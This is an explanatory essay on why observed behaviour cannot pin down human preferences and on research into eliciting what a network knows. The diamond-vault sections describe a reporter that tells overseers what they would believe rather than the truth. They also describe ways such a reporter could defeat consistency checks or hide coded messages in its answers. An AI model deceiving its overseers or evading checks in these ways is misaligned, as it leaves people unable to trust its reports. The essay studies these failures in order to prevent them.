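Further tests can show whether a fine-tuned language model has learned a narrow rule or a broad one, because the two rules disagree on some prompts. But competing explanations of human behaviour can agree on what a person would do in every situation. This is a problem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for inferring a person's goals from their actions so that an AI system can help with those goals without anyone having to write them down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that actions alone don't rule out any goals, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

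They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- The **policy** π gives the action the person takes in each situation.
- The **reward function** R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- The **planner** p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

The observer knows π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Any such pair is *compatible* with the behaviour.

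### Four explanations of one morning

Every evening, Nina sets an alarm for six and puts her running shoes by the door. Every morning, she switches the alarm off and goes back to sleep. At least four pairs are compatible with this:

| Explanation | What Nina wants | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | to be fit | sensibly in the evening, but comfort wins at six | help her get up |
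| Perfectly rational | to set the alarm and then stay in bed | always takes the action with the highest reward | leave her alone |
| Perfectly anti-rational | to leave the alarm unset and get up at six | always takes the action with the lowest reward | make her do the reverse |
| No wants | nothing | does the same things whatever the rewards are | anything, since nothing matters to her |

The perfectly rational explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Nina does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational one assigns −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. In the last explanation, every reward is 0 and the planner outputs her policy regardless.

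We can build these three explanations from any policy, so they match Nina's behaviour in every situation. Researchers could separate the CoinRun agent's two possible goals by moving the coin, but no similar test can separate these explanations. Asking Nina doesn't help either, because her answer is another action that all three explanations match. If she says that she wants to be fit, the anti-rational explanation is that she chose the action she least wanted to take.

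The general theorem also follows from the planner that ignores its input. For any policy and any reward function, a planner that always outputs that policy turns that reward function into that policy. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

A tie of this kind would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make identical predictions, we can use either one to make them. But a helper has to act on what Nina wants, not just predict her behaviour, and the table's last column shows how much the advice differs.

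Armstrong and Mindermann measure the potential harm by the helper's regret, its shortfall from the best possible total reward. Write V for the total that the helper's plan achieves under R, and let the best and worst possible totals be V_max and V_min. If the true reward function is −R instead, every total changes sign, so the two regrets are

V_max − V under R, and V − V_min under −R.

The helper's regrets under the two reward functions add up to V_max − V_min, the largest regret possible under R. So whatever the helper does, its regret under one of them is at least half that maximum, and Nina's behaviour is compatible with both.

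### Why a preference for short descriptions doesn't help

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by a pair's Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces it. One might expect the ordinary explanation to be simple by this measure, since a few goals and biases may describe a person's behaviour much more briefly than a list of every action.

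But the other explanations can use the same shortcut. Take the shortest program for *any* compatible pair (p, R). Extend it so that it applies p to R, which gives π, then wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward function of zero. The result is a program for the explanation with no wants. The extra steps take some fixed number of bits, c, so

K(no wants) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one, so the explanation that attributes no wants is within c bits of the minimum. The same argument works for the perfectly rational and anti-rational explanations, which need only a search for the highest or lowest reward.

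The ordinary explanation also has a mirror image. Write −p for the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p does. Given the reward function −R, it reverses the signs back and produces the same policy:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

In Nina's case, the mirror-image explanation is that she wants to be unfit but plans as though she wanted to be fit. This explanation's complexity is also within c bits of the original's.

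These theorems hold for programming languages in which c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable language meets this condition because the extra steps are basic, but which languages count as reasonable is a judgement. Someone could rig a language to describe the ordinary explanation with a single symbol.

The theorems don't prove that the ordinary explanation is less likely than the contrived ones. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability and c is 20, an ordinary explanation that happened to be the shortest could still be about a million times as likely as the one with no wants. To show that the ordinary explanation is less likely, Armstrong and Mindermann also need it to be more than a few bits longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

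Their main argument is that the ordinary explanation contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people offered, but not how much of each price was a mistake. People's judgements about these mistakes differ between cultures and individuals, and even the order of the questions can change them. Choosing one division between wants and mistakes therefore takes extra bits of information. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has found a simple rule for this division, despite a very long search.

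The conjecture is plausible, but it may not be enough. Suppose the choices take b bits to specify, and every way of making them gives a reasonable explanation. Each explanation is then 2ᵇ times less likely than one without the extra bits, but there are 2ᵇ of them, so together they are about as likely as that one.

The mirror images are a more serious problem. Every reasonable explanation has one, and a program that looks for the lowest number is as short as one that looks for the highest. If R and −R are equally likely, every action has an expected reward of zero, and the helper has no reason to choose one action over another.

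A complexity penalty can rule out a memorised table of sums once there are enough examples, because the table is long. When we infer what people want from what they do, the unintended explanations are among the shortest available, so a stronger penalty would favour them more.

Other measures of complexity don't help much. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the explanation that the agent wants nothing, where every reward is zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the explanations that the agent is perfectly rational or perfectly anti-rational. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the explanation that the agent wants nothing, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. One could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a hybrid could then use one degenerate explanation in some situations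 and another in the rest.

### Assuming how people plan

People do judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, and see their result as a reason to look for a small set of them rather than give up.

Most inverse reinforcement learning already uses a strong inductive bias. It assumes that people choose perfectly or are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they take an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the total reward the action leads to if the person chooses well afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Either assumption rules out explanations in which people choose against their rewards or ignore them. But an observer who assumes perfect choice can still conclude that people want to do exactly what they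 do.

The Boltzmann version treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. Assuming random error doesn't show whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. A researcher can add a bias to the planner by hand, but it may be the wrong one. A model that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that the student loves writing through the night. An assistant could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

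Even a correct planner leaves some ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions different kinds of data can't separate. One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ is any function of the situation, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Over a whole sequence of steps the added terms cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every plan. The person's choices therefore don't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that no amount of data on behaviour in a fixed environment removes this ambiguity.

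The remaining ambiguity about the reward function is usually harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the candidates lead to the same behaviour. Fixing the planner also makes a preference for simplicity useful again, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one to choose among those candidates.

A change of environment can make the ambiguity harmful. Suppose a bus is on time half the time, and a commuter acts as though the trip were worth 0 on average. Rewards of +1 for an on-time trip and −1 for a late one fit this behaviour, and so do −1 and +1. If a new timetable makes the bus always punctual, one reward function recommends taking it and the other recommends avoiding it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the effects of actions change, the inferred reward can be almost anything. (This strong result requires rewards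 that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.)

Observing people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that such data can guarantee good behaviour in new environments even when they don't fully identify the reward, if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes.

Knowing how a person is irrational can also help us infer what they want. If someone always picks the better of two options, their choices reveal only which one they prefer. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, how often they pick the better option also reveals how much more they value it, with 73% of the time meaning 1 unit more and 88% meaning 2 units more. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, while an optimist risks the hole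 to reach the larger reward, so only the optimist's path reveals which reward is larger.

All this depends on knowing the planner accurately. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure errors in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, for an equivalent reward function, to 1, for the opposite one. They prove that with the standard planners, even a tiny mistake about the discount factor can cause an error of 0.5 or more.

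Potential shaping explains why. Suppose a person's true discount factor is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98. Adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the person's reward function, where Φ is a function of the state, doesn't change their behaviour. But the observer expects only changes of the form 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to leave behaviour unchanged, and the two terms differ by 0.01Φ(s′). Since Φ can be as large as we like, two people can behave identically while having reward functions that are very different by the observer's standard.

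These are worst cases, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can cause a large mistake, but they note that the proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. They recommend being cautious when using the method to learn what people want, and checking the inferred rewards carefully.

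### Learning the planner from known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn demonstrators' biases instead of assuming particular ones. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Six made no random errors. One of these chose perfectly, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation in one of two ways. The remaining six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise. The planner was a neural network that took a map and its rewards as input and produced actions.

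In one method, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards for another 1,000. In a second method, they had no known rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then learned the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

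| Treatment of the planner | Demonstrators without noise | With noise | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed perfect | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

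The last row is close to an experimental demonstration of the theorem. Without a starting assumption of rationality, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, even though the planner network had weight decay. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. Anyone choosing a method by its accuracy on held-out behaviour would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

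Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successful versions, concluding that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. When an exact planning program replaced the network, inference from the perfect demonstrator reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Their conclusion holds for most of the demonstrators without noise, but the exact program scored only 8.7% on the noisy version of the perfect demonstrator. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below either successful learned version.

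In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) removed the planner. They trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards, and it scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The method treats behaviour as a sign of a goal rather than an attempt to achieve it, so it can also learn from gestures or failed attempts. They prove that, with enough data, its inferences become as good as the behaviour allows.

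These methods avoid the impossibility result because the known rewards supply information that behaviour doesn't contain. The guarantee for direct prediction holds only if people behave the same way when the system is used as they did in the training examples. Goals are easiest to know when an experimenter assigns the task, such as moving an object to a target, but a person's biases in such tasks may differ from those that keep Nina in bed. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks.

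People also change how they plan as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves that some methods can do this under certain assumptions about how the learner improves, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

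An observer may also need to know what a person perceives. Suppose we can see which slot machine someone plays but not whether it pays out. If the player mistakes a fifth of losses for wins, a machine that wins 50% of the time will seem to win 60% of the time. The player will then make the same choices as someone who perceives every result correctly on a machine that does win 60% of the time. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a result of this kind and argues that the observer has to intervene rather than just watch. Changing the payouts or correcting the player's perception could separate these two cases, but no intervention could separate Nina's four explanations, because they all predict the same responses from her.

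Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in, and two opposite motives could explain why. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

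If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her estimate of winning came from the cards or from Bob's manner. Two programs with the same policy can differ internally, so the theorem about policies doesn't rule out this kind of evidence. But reading a program this way assumes that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. A brain has no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out which activity represents a belief and which represents a want.

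## Training an AI to report what it knows

Researchers can record every number inside a neural network, but the numbers don't come with labels saying what they mean. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether a network could be trained to answer questions in plain language about what it has worked out. They describe two very different ways of answering that fit the same training data, only one of which is honest, and five kinds of penalty that might favour the honest one. For each penalty, they also describe a situation in which it could fail.

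### The guarded diamond

In their example, an AI system operates the many sensors and mechanical defences of a vault that protects a diamond. The system contains a *predictor*, a network that takes a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record next. A search program runs many sequences through the predictor, a model trained on people's judgements scores the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video scores highest.

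Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. To predict the video correctly when a screen goes up, the predictor must account for the screen. It "knows" about the tampering in the sense that its internal activity reflects the screen and its prediction depends on that activity, but people see only the video.

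The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The designer trains the reporter on situations simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, including clumsy attempts at tampering, and hopes that it will also answer truthfully when people can't tell.

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities. *Inference* means calculating how likely the unknown variables are to have various values, given the known ones. The person's net has variables such as the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have no such variable, but instead one for each point in space that records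 what is there. Two reporters are then possible:

- The **direct translator** computes the person's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then picks the person's value that covers that place.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and does inference in the person's net. It works out what a person would conclude from watching.

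If the camera shows a theft, both reporters answer that the diamond is gone. If a screen hides the theft, the translator still gives that answer, but the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. The training examples include only cases that people understood, so both reporters answer all of them correctly.

Mistakes in the labels would make training favour the human simulator over the honest reporter, because the simulator can reproduce people's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They argue that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, and careful labelling might achieve it. They also expect realistic regularisation to rule out some contrived solutions, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in one particular year, when it always says "banana". The human simulator is harder to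 rule out because it is a coherent rule, and close to the one that produced the labels.

### Why better examples may not be enough

Examples on which the two reporters disagree would let training favour one over the other, but they require correct labels for events that people misunderstand. A person could produce some by operating the vault, trying to fool other people, and then labelling what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. An observer who checks only three might miss the one the operator used, and a reporter that simulates this observer would make the same mistake. But a reporter that simulates an ideally careful observer, who checks all hundred, would get every label right and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

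Christiano and colleagues argue that even if AI assistants taught people more physics, the predictor could still have knowledge that the best-informed person lacks, because gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. People could instead adopt whichever net makes the best predictions, but that net may have no variable for a diamond, and then they could use it to label only the video. In the worst case, therefore, the designer also needs an inductive bias that favours the translator.

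### Penalties on complexity and computing time

The proposed penalties depend on how the reporter computes its answers. Since the two reporters fit the training data equally well, training favours the one with the lower penalty.

At first, a complexity penalty such as weight decay seems to favour the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each thing that people ask about. The designer could increase this difference by training a separate reporter for a single question, because the translator would then have much less to specify but the simulator would still need the whole human model.

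However, the human model stays the same size whatever the predictor, while the size of the dictionary may depend on how the predictor represents the world. To report how many people are in a room, the dictionary can be short if the predictor represents solid bodies. It may have to be longer if the predictor represents molecules, longer still for atoms, and even longer for fields.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. A translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave,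 and the researchers assume that the length of these rules grows more slowly. So if the objects contain enough cells, the simulator can be the simpler reporter.

A penalty on computing time gives the translator another advantage. The translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done in its own net, whereas the simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to consult very many of them, while the simulator's work doesn't grow with the predictor if inference in the human net is easy enough. Some inference is infeasible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but both reporters could fail to answer a question about the message, and then the question wouldn't distinguish them.

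Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They leave open the possibility that questions chosen to be hard for a simulator but easy for a translator could give the translator a lasting advantage.

### A penalty on reading late variables

The human simulator needs the predicted video, which is the last thing the predictor computes. A penalty could therefore count all the computation behind an answer, including the predictor's computation of whatever the reporter reads. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator also needs the prediction of the rip, because the rip determines what a person would believe.

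Sometimes, though, what people will believe is settled before the facts are. A skilled thief might first make the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then take the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it.

A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this rule saves time on even some of the training examples, the penalty can favour it. The rule then gives the wrong answer when the thief takes the diamond but people will think it is safe. Such a reporter may often translate honestly, but it also contains a contrived exception.

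### A penalty on working with many predictors

A translator depends on the details of one predictor. If it detects the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, it will give nonsense with a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with.

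This can be justified in terms of description length. Someone who knows the human model and has a good translation also knows a lot about the predictor. The translator's weights could therefore also help describe the predictor, which might make the predictor and translator together shorter to describe than the predictor and simulator together.

A human simulator can avoid the penalty for working with many predictors by comparing one random detail of the predictor with a stored description before each answer. If they differ, it gives a nonsensical answer, so it works with only one predictor. The stored description would be very long for a predictor with no regularities. But a large predictor can have a short description if it uses the same rules everywhere, just as three rules describe how a Game of Life grid of any size changes.

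A realistic predictor would also have to represent likely starting conditions, including human psychology, which would make its description much longer. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make the penalty work, but they don't consider the question settled.

### A penalty on inconsistent answers

Answers that look reasonable one at a time can form a strange pattern together. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a feature of the vault's actions, such as repeatedly reading one location in a computer's memory, helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor's net includes this connection, but people don't know about it. When the feature is present, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half of such cases. People assign 1% to each, so they think the two explanations for a safe-looking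 diamond are equally likely.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

The simulator divides the safe-looking cases equally between the two explanations and almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. Its reports of the two explanations therefore have a strong negative correlation. The translator's answers lack this correlation, so a penalty could target it.

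A dishonest reporter could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to cancel them. It would first have to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, and running the full predictor many times would take a lot of compute. But it might find the same errors using a model only twice the size of the human model. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model, the extra compute would be negligible. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and think that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

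### How the costs change as the predictor grows

Most of these counterexamples depend on the same comparison. Let T(N) be the translator's penalty with a predictor of size N, and H the penalty on a plain human simulator. Let B be the extra cost of a patch that gets the simulator past a particular test, such as a spot check or a routine for cancelling correlations. The translator wins if

T(N) < H + B.

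If T(N) grows without limit while H and B stay roughly fixed, training favours the simulator once N is large enough, however strong the penalty is. The table uses invented numbers, with H = 1,000, B = 500 and T(N) = N/1,000.

| Size of predictor | Translator | Plain simulator | Patched simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,200,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

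A simple complexity penalty favours the simulator over the translator once the predictor is larger than a million. Adding a test that the simulator can pass only with the patch raises this limit to 1.5 million, which changes the result in the middle row but not in the last one. If the penalty for the patch were 50,000, the limit would be 51 million. Better tests therefore help, but a large enough predictor will still exceed the limit unless the penalty for the patch also grows with the predictor. Penalising computing time and checking consistency are attractive because they might make that penalty grow.

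The human simulator is more complex than the intended solution when the predictor is small, but simpler when the predictor is large. In modular addition, by contrast, the unintended solution was a lookup table that grew with the dataset, while the intended rule stayed the same size.

The conclusion also depends on how fast the translator's T(N) grows. If T(N) started at 100 in the top row but rose by only 100 with each tenfold increase in the predictor's size, it would not reach 1,500 until the predictor was 100 trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues do not estimate the real rate, but they note that adding layers of physical detail can't go on indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity.

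### Random, scrambled and coded answers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and a counterexample to each.

Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen behind a perfect screen in another, the videos are identical, so a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases and a translator doesn't. But a simulator can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary without indicating whether the diamond is there.

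Others tried to recognise a human simulator by its contents. If a reporter contains a model of people, a second network might be able to use the reporter's internal activity to predict human behaviour. But a program can have a scrambled version that gives the same answers and is useless for any other task. If simulating a person is much easier than translating, even a scrambled simulator can be easier than a translator.

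A more popular idea was to reward answers that help another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random or useless answers would fail this test, but a reporter could pass it by hiding messages in its answers. It could choose between two phrasings with the same meaning, or use a code to answer questions that people can't check. Restricting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency would block the easiest ways to do this. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could still encode messages in its answers about facts that the video leaves open, such as whether tampering has occurred. It acknowledged that this requires a further pessimistic assumption, that such a code takes little computation, and gave prizes to proposals that forced it to add an assumption of this kind.

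Sam Marks's winning entry relied on smoothness. Across ten hypothetical thefts, the screen goes up faster each time, until in the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. A translator's answers barely change between the ninth theft and the tenth, but a simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes its internal state only slightly but greatly changes what that state represents.

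Another winning idea was to address the growth argument by training a series of gradually larger predictors and penalising only the change in the reporter from each one to the next. The first reporter is probably a translator, because translating for a small predictor incurs little penalty. With the invented numbers above, replacing the translator with a plain simulator would incur a penalty of 1,000 at any stage, while updating the translator would incur less as long as the predictor grew by less than a million at a time.

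The Alignment Research Center answered with the case of a predictor that develops a second, unrelated way of making predictions and gradually comes to depend on it. The translator then needs a whole new dictionary, which has to be added all at once. Simulating a person might require less at that point, so the reporter would probably translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest.

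### What the worst case leaves uncertain

These counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation must be possible but need not be likely, and one is enough to reject the strategy. Christiano and colleagues use this standard because they fear that a method suited to today's systems could stop working soon after AI systems surpass people, leaving little time to find another. The counterexamples show how regularisation could fail, but not how often it would.

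Christiano and his co-authors are more hopeful than their list of failures suggests. They first thought the hard part was finding any training objective that prefers the translator. By the time they published, several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure that any fundamental difficulty remained, as opposed to many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

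Christiano and colleagues would, if they had to use a powerful system at short notice, train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if *any* of them reported tampering. Only one reporter has to reveal each problem, and no single penalty has to be right. The method would stop being useful if training rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

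### Consistency as a training signal

Work on language models has tested a different way to find what a network knows. Collin Burns and co-authors, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), avoided human labels and used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model one version ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". A *probe*, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, turns the two versions into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the sum over all questions of

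(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this loss does not single out the truth. The questions can be sorted into any two groups, for example by whether they contain the letter q. A probe has zero loss if it scores the two answers to each question as 1 and 0 in one group, and as 0 and 1 in the other. With N questions, there are 2ᴺ ways to sort them, and the loss is the same for all of them. A real probe can't express all of these classifiers, and inductive biases determine which of the available ones it learns.

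To see which features such methods find in practice, Farquhar and colleagues tested several of them on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, using positive and negative film reviews. With ordinary prompts, the methods identified a review's sentiment well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the consistency probes identified the random word perfectly instead, although others with different starting weights did not.

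In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another test used short texts on different topics. According to the prompt, Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the consistency probes predicted Alice's answer for texts about companies, while still doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their starting weights. Two methods that don't use consistency remained accurate in this test.

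A probe that predicts Alice's opinion resembles the human simulator. Alice's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so a consistency check can't distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues expect more demanding checks to have the same weakness, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many kinds of people believe. They caution that the probe in the film-review test may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

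They also found that contrast-consistent search gives similar answers to a method that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the paired activity varies most. This suggests that the probes learn whatever is most prominent, much as the model in the two-instrument example relied on the sensor with the largest numbers. Contrast-consistent search removes one prominent difference, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

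### Reading the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one

Labels can work better if what the probe learns from easy questions carries over to hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. For addition problems, for instance, the error was to label a sum correct if its first digit was one too high.

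The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. Again, a probe could fit the training data equally well by learning to detect either the correct answer or the answer that the model is about to give, because the two differ only on Bob prompts.

Most probes in the middle layers tracked the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, which here measures how reliably a probe ranks true answers above false ones, not how many of its answers are correct. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. Bob's answers set a floor of 0.53 and Alice's set a ceiling of 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap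 in AUC.

In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer that was almost as informative as the best one. This rule roughly corresponds to the penalty on reading late variables, and in these models it mostly selected the intended solution.

Consistency probes recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when trained on the easy Alice questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This is disappointing because the method's appeal is that it can use questions nobody can label. But these probes rarely learned to follow the model's output, and Mallen and colleagues suggest building the same inductive bias into probes that use labels.

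The share recovered also rose with the underlying model's capability. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the case that worries Christiano and his co-authors, in which the network's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them takes a lot of computation. Here translation took little computation, because a weighted sum of the internal activity was enough to read the correct answer, even in Bob prompts. The fine-tuning method also mattered. In a comparison without the largest model, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap after low-rank fine-tuning and 69% after fine-tuning that changed every weight.

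A designer may need only a warning, rather than the right answer. Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to the probes' outputs on easy Alice questions and used it to flag unusual activity. Although it was fitted without any Bob questions, it separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUC of up to 0.95. It was nearly perfect on most of the tasks where the two names led to clearly different behaviour, and less accurate where fine-tuning had produced little difference.

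### Hidden words and second personas

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers. They trained a language model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both with methods that use only the model's answers and with tools that examine its internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders, and they present this as a proof of concept. Researchers can check a candidate word against the model's hints, but they have no such check for a report of undetectable tampering.

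*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of training a separate network to read the model's activity. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, which could make honest translation easier. But the model may also represent what people believe, and access to that would make simulating a person easier too. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility for reporters that share weights with the predictor, and doubt that sharing weights helps. If the persona is trained only on questions that people can check, honest translation and human simulation can still earn the same score.
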